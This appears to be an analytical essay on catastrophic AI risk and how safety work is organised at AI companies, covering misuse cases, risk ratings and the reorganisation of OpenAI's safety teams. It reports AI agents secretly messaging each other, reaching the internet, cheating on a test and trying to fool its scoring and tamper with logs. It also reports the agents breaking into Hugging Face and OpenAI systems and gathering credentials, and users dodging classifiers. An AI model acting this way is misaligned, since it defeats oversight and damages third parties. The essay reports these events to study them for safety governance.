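In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants described the project as civilian, but it was planned for a military institute. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the company that had resold access to Claude regained access within days. It then began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

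In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about adapting a strain of bird flu to mammals. The strain kills about half of the people with confirmed infections but doesn't spread efficiently between people. Anthropic's classifiers had limited the researcher to the company's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that Claude mostly gave clerical help, along with some help with planning.

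The classifiers did not stop the other three. A customer of another reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. Two more researchers worked on toxins, mostly with medical aims. One of them told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic says it designed the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons, so they let through novel research by experts.

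None of this shows that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, and the same experiments could lead to vaccines, medicines or warnings of a natural outbreak. The headline of Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* goes further than the evidence, but the article reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the situation "incredibly nuanced". When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

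Scientists' good intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent a catastrophe, though. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist today could be just as mistaken about an institute's aims.

Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of imminent biological threats. They do show that capable laboratories want the best AI models enough to evade controls. This makes it seem more plausible that AI could help states and trained experts, but adds no evidence that it could help a lone novice, since none of the five cases involves one. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and techniques.

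### Cyberattacks that people ordered

Attackers have already used AI in cyberattacks on real organisations. The same Anthropic report describes a group it links to Russian espionage, which used AI at every stage of its operations and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Other attackers wanted money, including one that used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaching a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

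In these cases, Anthropic saw the intent and the harm directly. The losses were serious but fell well short of the deaths or economic damage in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The closest thing to an attack on infrastructure was criminals' claim that they could control electric car charging in the homes of an energy company's customers. A catastrophic attack would need someone who wanted to destroy things, but most of these attackers had more to gain if systems kept running.

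### What the Hugging Face breach showed

Nobody ordered the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to training that began in the spring. On May 12 an agent left a note for other agents in a system that OpenAI used to distribute software packages. The agents weren't supposed to communicate or reach the internet, but over the following weeks they found ways to do both.

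OpenAI later gave agents ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Almost all the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere, including on Hugging Face, and used several previously unknown security flaws to get in.

Most of the agents had already found the answer they were supposed to submit. They had read online that the test also checked how an agent found it, so they kept attacking to make their cheating look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

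The damage was real but limited. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

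The agents showed high capability, and their reasoning contained no plan to hurt anyone, but they did some of what researchers worry about. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group. One hesitated over attacking a real company, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Others refused, including one that wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left.

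OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" that shows today's models could cause loss of control. The company stopped the agents and locked the main model away once it understood what was happening, but that was almost ten weeks after the first note, even though one of its teams had noticed some of the activity in late May. Whether this was already loss of control depends on how much weight one gives to that delay. A catastrophe would require agents that people couldn't stop even after noticing them, or that did irreparable damage before people stopped them.

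The test conditions also made the breach more likely. OpenAI had switched off many of the protections its customers' systems have. It later found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software in the test cut the rate at which a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved those monitors with the benefit of hindsight, and the next incident may look different.

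According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research to join its investigation, and they worked at its offices for a total of six days. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), counts about 1,200 agents using the message board. Within four hours, the agents had worked out a way to cheat on any task in the test. They then spent days trying to fool the scoring system and tried to tamper with its logs.

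OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. This leaves out the weeks in which the behaviour developed and most of the later attack on OpenAI itself. The public has mainly OpenAI's account of both.

In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, Axios reports. Using the number of such incidents to estimate how often a big one will come, as one might with asteroids, is unreliable because the result depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as the damage grows. As an invented example, suppose there are three incidents a year that each do $10 million of damage. If each tenfold increase in damage makes incidents a tenth as common, one that does $10 billion of damage comes about once in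 333 years. If it makes them a third as common, one comes every nine years on average. There have been too few incidents to tell which pattern is right, and the pattern may change with every new generation of models.

The breach is strong evidence against the view that AI systems do only what people tell them to. But it is much weaker evidence for Christiano's 15 percent estimate, which also depends on how fast AI improves and whether better safeguards arrive in time.

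### How Anthropic turns evidence into a rating

A company can't wait for a reliable probability before deciding what to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains how the company judges risks without one. For each threat, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen and how large it would be. It then considers what its models can do, how they behave, and what its safeguards would prevent, and finally rates the risk in words. The report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

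| Threat | What Anthropic concluded about Opus 4.6 | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | It has no dangerous goals that it pursues consistently | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | It is far from able to do this | Very low |
| Individuals or small groups make a known chemical or biological weapon | It knows a lot, but has strict protections | Very low but not negligible |
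| Better-resourced groups make a new one | It can't yet give them significant help | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

New weapons get the highest rating, although Anthropic thought the model wasn't yet capable enough to help make them. The company calls this threat "inherently uncertain", and the rating seems to allow for the chance that Anthropic has misjudged the model, which is roughly what Ord and colleagues recommend.

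Anthropic would be most worried about sabotage if models did important technical work with as little supervision as senior staff, because harm would then be "highly plausible". It rates the current risk as very low, based on four claims. Earlier models and the way Anthropic trains them give little reason to expect dangerous goals. Tests of Opus 4.6 didn't find any. The model isn't good enough at deception to have hidden them during those tests. It also has limited ability to reason in secret or carry out long projects alone.

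Three of these four claims depend at least partly on tests of the model. If the model could fool those tests, the second and third claims would fail and the fourth would be in doubt. The fourth is also likely to stop being true, because companies are training models to do longer projects.

Rating the risk in words instead of numbers avoids false precision, but it also makes the rating hard to check. "Very low but not negligible" could mean 1 in 10,000 a year or 1 in 10 million, and in the earlier expected-harm calculation, prevention was worth a thousand times as much at the first figure as at the second. Anthropic concludes from its ratings that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", but an outsider can't repeat that test without knowing roughly what probabilities the words stand for.

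Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic largely evaluates its own work applies here too. The report does make that work easier to check, because a critic can dispute one of the four claims without having to guess at the reasoning. Anthropic also assesses both how much risk its own models add to what other companies' models already pose and what the risk would be if every company had similar models and safeguards. The second assessment helps to catch small increases in risk that add up across companies.

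Anthropic's "very low" can be consistent with Hubinger's "over 10 percent". The ratings cover the models Anthropic had in February, while Hubinger was mostly worried about superintelligent systems that nobody has built yet. If most of the danger lies in future models, a good rating today is weak evidence about the risk over the next decade, and Anthropic has to keep repeating the assessment.

The biology ratings already look dated. In its September misuse report, Anthropic wrote that its 2025 models were clearly too weak to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer say this about its latest models. It had launched one of these, Fable 5, with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

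## Should the work sit in a separate team?

A company that has to reassess its risks with every new model can give the people who do this their own team, with its own head and budget, or place them in the teams that train the models and build the products. OpenAI has tried both since 2023, and in August 2026 it denied a report that it no longer had a catastrophe team.

### What a separate team protects

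A team whose only job is testing for dangerous biology is less likely to neglect the tests. An engineer who divides the week between those tests and scam filters will hear about scams constantly because customers complain, but nobody will complain about a skipped biology test. After a few busy months, the tests may be out of date even though no one decided to drop them.

A single team is also more likely to notice when two modest dangers combine into a large one. Suppose a biology specialist finds that a model could guide a novice through most of the steps in making a virus, but couldn't help them get the DNA. Elsewhere in the company, a cyber specialist finds that the model can break into the ordering systems of small businesses. Each might report a result just below the threshold. Someone who read both reports would ask whether the model could help an attacker get past a DNA supplier's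 checks.

A separate team with a name and a head also gives outsiders someone to question. Journalists could report on changes to OpenAI's Preparedness team because they knew it existed. If a company reassigned a biology specialist on a product team to other work, outsiders would probably never find out.

But a separate team has only the resources and influence that executives give it. OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power the company had promised, according to a Fortune report cited by Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. In April 2025, a former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures at OpenAI were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working on it. OpenAI's Preparedness team was a year and a half old by then, so having a named team had not made responsibilities clear even to some people inside the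 company.

### What specialists inside other teams can do

OpenAI's main argument for moving safety staff closer to researchers is that its development has sped up. In a July 2026 memo, which Zeff reported for WIRED, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the company was training models much faster and had greatly shortened its release cycles. He said it therefore had "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever. Chen wanted safety staff involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

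A team that receives a finished model may have very little time to test it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI said this description was not very fair. A specialist who works alongside the people training the model can start earlier, and knows which tools and settings bring out its full abilities. Starting early matters even more when the training itself is dangerous. For example, OpenAI's agents began communicating without permission during training, long before anyone would have prepared a release.

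A colleague who helped build the system and can suggest a fix may also be harder to ignore. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes how a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them.

The drawback is that these specialists share their colleagues' deadlines. If the manager who decides their promotions is also responsible for the launch date, the specialists have a reason to describe a worrying result as an open question. A lone biologist in a team of fifty engineers may also have nobody nearby who can spot a mistake in the biology.

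Chen's argument is convincing about when safety staff should get involved, but less convincing about who should manage them. A specialist could work with the researchers from the first day of training and still report to someone who has no stake in the launch.

### Preparedness changes hands

OpenAI's Preparedness team had three heads in its first 33 months, and none of them lasted a year.

| Date | Head of Preparedness | What changed |
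|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Aleksander Mądry | OpenAI founded the team |
| July 2024 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Mądry moved to research on reasoning |
| March 2025 | Apparently nobody | Candela moved to a team working on healthcare |
| February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic |
| End of July 2026 | Disputed | Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI |

OpenAI told its staff that Mądry would have a "bigger role within the research organization". But a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job appeared far less prominent. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had once been the only person in a safety role who was "empowered at all".

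OpenAI reorganized its preparedness work when Candela left. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared it, including capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. OpenAI had also put all governance of these risks under the Safety Advisory Group. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the group for a one-year term. So OpenAI had spread out much of the work 15 months before the reported closure.

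The company then seems to have decided it needed a single leader after all. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness at $555,000 a year plus equity (Rogelberg, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, 2025). The new head would lead the technical strategy behind the Preparedness Framework and put it into practice (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). Sam Altman's post about the job mentioned users' mental health as well as cybersecurity, biology and self-improving systems, which suggests that even this role wasn't clearly separate from work on everyday harms.

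Scandinaro took the job in February and warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. The post had apparently been empty for about ten months before that, and Scandinaro held it for about five months.

OpenAI had closed other safety teams in the meantime: Superalignment in May 2024, AGI Readiness that October, and Mission Alignment in February 2026. Closing a team didn't always end its work. AGI Readiness had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's new chief economist took over responsibility for some of its work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said that some Superalignment staff continued similar projects on other teams.

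*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people had worked on the safety of AGI at the company and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. He thought those who left had given up individually as the company focused more on products. The reorganisations may have resulted from that shift as much as they caused the departures.

### The dispute of August 2026

Chen's July memo put OpenAI's safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving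 as part of company reorganization* (2026) noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as saying the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One source told the Financial Times that staff felt "a bubbling sense of anxiety" about whether the company was paying enough attention.

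On August 18 OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain as head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts agree on most of the facts: the work continues, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for separate subjects, and Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI with a narrower job. They disagree about whether the specialists still form a team. We know from OpenAI's statement that the specialists have the same boss, but not whether they share a budget, meet regularly or have anyone below Jain whose whole job is to compare their results. Those details would settle the question better than what the group is called.

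Since at least 2025, Preparedness had not been formally responsible for deciding that a model had reached a critical threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders accept or reject them. The reorganisation therefore changed who gathers the evidence more than who decides what to do about it, although The Next Web worried that no named team would now be responsible for the threshold decision. A change in the advisory group could matter more, and Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Agarwal's one-year term as chair should have ended months earlier, and the framework doesn't name the group's members, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the departure made.

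OpenAI has since made some major decisions under the new arrangement. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes how Glaese and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained the new safety requirements to reporters during the August slowdown. Both are research leaders, which fits Brockman's account of integration. In September Jain gave the reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. The Next Web had suggested judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced the next pause or someone else discovered it. OpenAI did fairly well on that test, although the cancelled model would also have been a poor product.

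David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He said he had led the writing of the safety reports for major launches. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as systems become more capable. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that he wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", modeled on nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's criticism is mostly about how the company learns, and moving people between teams wouldn't address it.

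### Would a separate team have stopped the breach?

OpenAI had a Preparedness team, and someone leading it, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's account shows that a warning can get lost even when such a team exists. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the message board the agents had improvised and getting online without permission. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the software package system that held the board. The leaders who handled the crash didn't know about the board or understand what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the system, accidentally erasing the board, and restarted the cybersecurity tests. By July 8, the agents had built a new board.

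Somebody who knew about both events might have kept the tests switched off, which supports the argument for having people who look at all the threats together. But a team with roughly that purpose already existed, and OpenAI hasn't said which team saw the first signs, though it may have been Preparedness.

OpenAI monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its internal coding agents because it considered these the riskiest uses, but it didn't monitor the cybersecurity tests in question. Whoever runs such tests, whether or not they are a separate team, needs someone else to check that the tests are contained.

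OpenAI's main organisational remedy doesn't depend on whether the work sits in a separate team. The company promised clearer rules on when staff must raise an alarm, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run. The most serious alerts now go to safety, security and research staff at once. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This should help the least senior person on duty, who no longer has to persuade anyone that the danger is real before work stops. Managers still have some room to disagree, because the pause is only "expected".

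### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studies models' dangerous abilities, and its Safeguards staff do most of the work of blocking misuse. Safeguards covers harms "from low to catastrophic", so it deals with both scams and weapons. Anthropic therefore doesn't need two sets of classifiers or two systems for investigating accounts, and a pattern of small abuses can alert staff to a larger one. This arrangement also brings back the risk that daily problems will crowd out rare ones. Anthropic reduces that risk by hiring specialists in weapons risks within Safeguards.

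Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees its scaling policy. In October 2024 it gave this role to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was already its chief science officer. Kaplan would understand the models as well as anyone and would be hard to ignore. But he also had a large stake in the research that the policy might slow down.

Google DeepMind has researchers who work on dangerous-capability tests and alignment, and councils that review what they find. Its Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and projects against Google's AI principles. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, focuses on extreme risks from very powerful systems. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google said such bodies would review the response plan when a model reached an early-warning threshold. A council can bring together people who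 would otherwise see only their own part of the problem, but it depends on researchers to raise the right problems, and its members usually have other jobs.

These companies' records can't show which arrangement works best. Anthropic organises its work differently from OpenAI, but its models also broke into real systems during tests. None of the companies has had a catastrophe, and they differ in much more than how they are organised.

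### Lessons from a refinery and a space shuttle

After catastrophes in older industries, investigators have studied how the companies and agencies involved were organised. On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180.

A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker examined BP's five American refineries and reported in January 2007. It distinguished personal safety, which means preventing accidents such as falls and vehicle crashes, from process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic leaks. BP had greatly improved its personal safety, but the panel found that managers had mistaken the falling injury rate for evidence that they were also controlling process hazards.

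An AI company could make the same mistake with everyday misuse. Its executives may conclude that its safety work is going well because it blocks more scams each month and receives fewer complaints about offensive answers, even though those numbers are almost no help in judging whether someone could use the model to make a weapon.

The Baker Panel also found that BP had many people working on process safety but no high-ranking leader dedicated to it in the refining business. BP gave its refinery managers a lot of freedom without clearly defining what they had to achieve on process safety. These findings point to a risk of spreading specialists across teams. But the panel didn't want headquarters to take over the work. It recommended clearer responsibilities for managers at every level, better support for them, separate measurements for process safety, and an independent monitor who would report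 to BP's board for at least five years.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its left wing during launch. The accident board found that foam had come off on more than 80 percent of the missions with usable pictures, although the shuttle's design requirements didn't allow it. Managers had begun to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem because earlier shuttles had returned safely. Engineers tried to get pictures of the damaged wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests.

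NASA already had safety staff with a separate title, but they lacked independence and expertise. They depended on the shuttle programme for money, and they attended the important meetings but said little. The board explained that the staff could either approve the programme's analysis or try to win an argument against people who nearly always had more information.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. It would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. In the version NASA later developed, engineers with technical authority work closely with a project but get their funding from elsewhere. An AI company could do the same with a biology specialist, who might work with a model's developers every day without depending on their manager for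 pay or promotion.

It is hard to say how much NASA's reforms helped. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. Two of the first 113 flights had ended in disaster, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already about two in three:

(111/113)^22 ≈ 0.68

The two investigations also worked backwards from a disaster. They didn't count the organisations that had the same weaknesses but never had an accident.

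The lessons from refineries and shuttles are harder to apply to AI. Refinery engineers know what can explode, and they can count leaks and overfilled tanks as early signs of trouble. AI companies have only begun to collect similar signs, and a new model can have abilities that the last one lacked. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which isn't a problem when inspecting a refinery.

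NASA's technical authority also had written requirements to enforce. OpenAI had no published pass mark for its alignment tests when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. If an independent team has no clear standard to apply, executives can counter its judgment with their own.

AI companies also release models more often than NASA launched shuttles, and they can lose customers within days. NASA launched only a few shuttles in a typical year and had no rival ready to take its passengers, yet the accident board still found that schedule pressure had affected decisions. Frequent releases and competition make a slow outside review more expensive for an AI company, and they also give it a stronger reason to keep the people who run launches from controlling the reviewer's pay and career.

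### Lines of defence

Jonas Schuett, who studies how AI companies manage risk, has proposed using specialists both inside and outside the development teams. Schuett's *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) adapts a model common in banking and other industries. The people who build and sell the product are responsible for managing its risks. Separate risk staff advise them, check their work and challenge it. Internal auditors then examine whether both groups are doing their jobs, and report to the board instead of to management.

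Schuett argues that this could reveal gaps where nobody has taken charge of a risk, make risk management more effective and help the board supervise executives. OpenAI's lost warning from May is an example of such a gap, since one team saw the behaviour and another was responsible for responding.

Some invented numbers show why two kinds of specialist may be better than one. Suppose specialists inside a research team notice 80 percent of serious problems, but deadline pressure means that they report only 60 percent of the problems they notice. They would report 48 percent of the total. A separate team notices only half of the problems because it knows the system less well, but it reports 95 percent of those, or 47.5 percent of the total. Neither is clearly better. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them reports a given problem is

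1 − (1 − 0.48)(1 − 0.475) ≈ 0.73

A separate team helps less if it relies on the other specialists' test results, because both will then tend to miss the same things. It also helps less if each group assumes that the other is checking. Critics of the model often point out that banks had risk departments and auditors before the 2008 financial crisis.

OpenAI has parts of this structure. Its researchers and embedded specialists manage risks directly, and the Safety Advisory Group challenges their conclusions. But the group consists of company leaders from different departments, and some may be judging work they also manage. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions, though it needs a source of information other than the executives it supervises.

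Schuett addressed that problem in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*. An auditor could check whether anyone ran the tests the framework requires, whether the results reached the people who made the decision, and whether those people wrote down their reasons for going ahead. None of this would require the auditor to decide whether a model could help make a virus. An auditor at OpenAI could also interview the cyber, biology and self-improvement specialists separately and ask who compares their findings.
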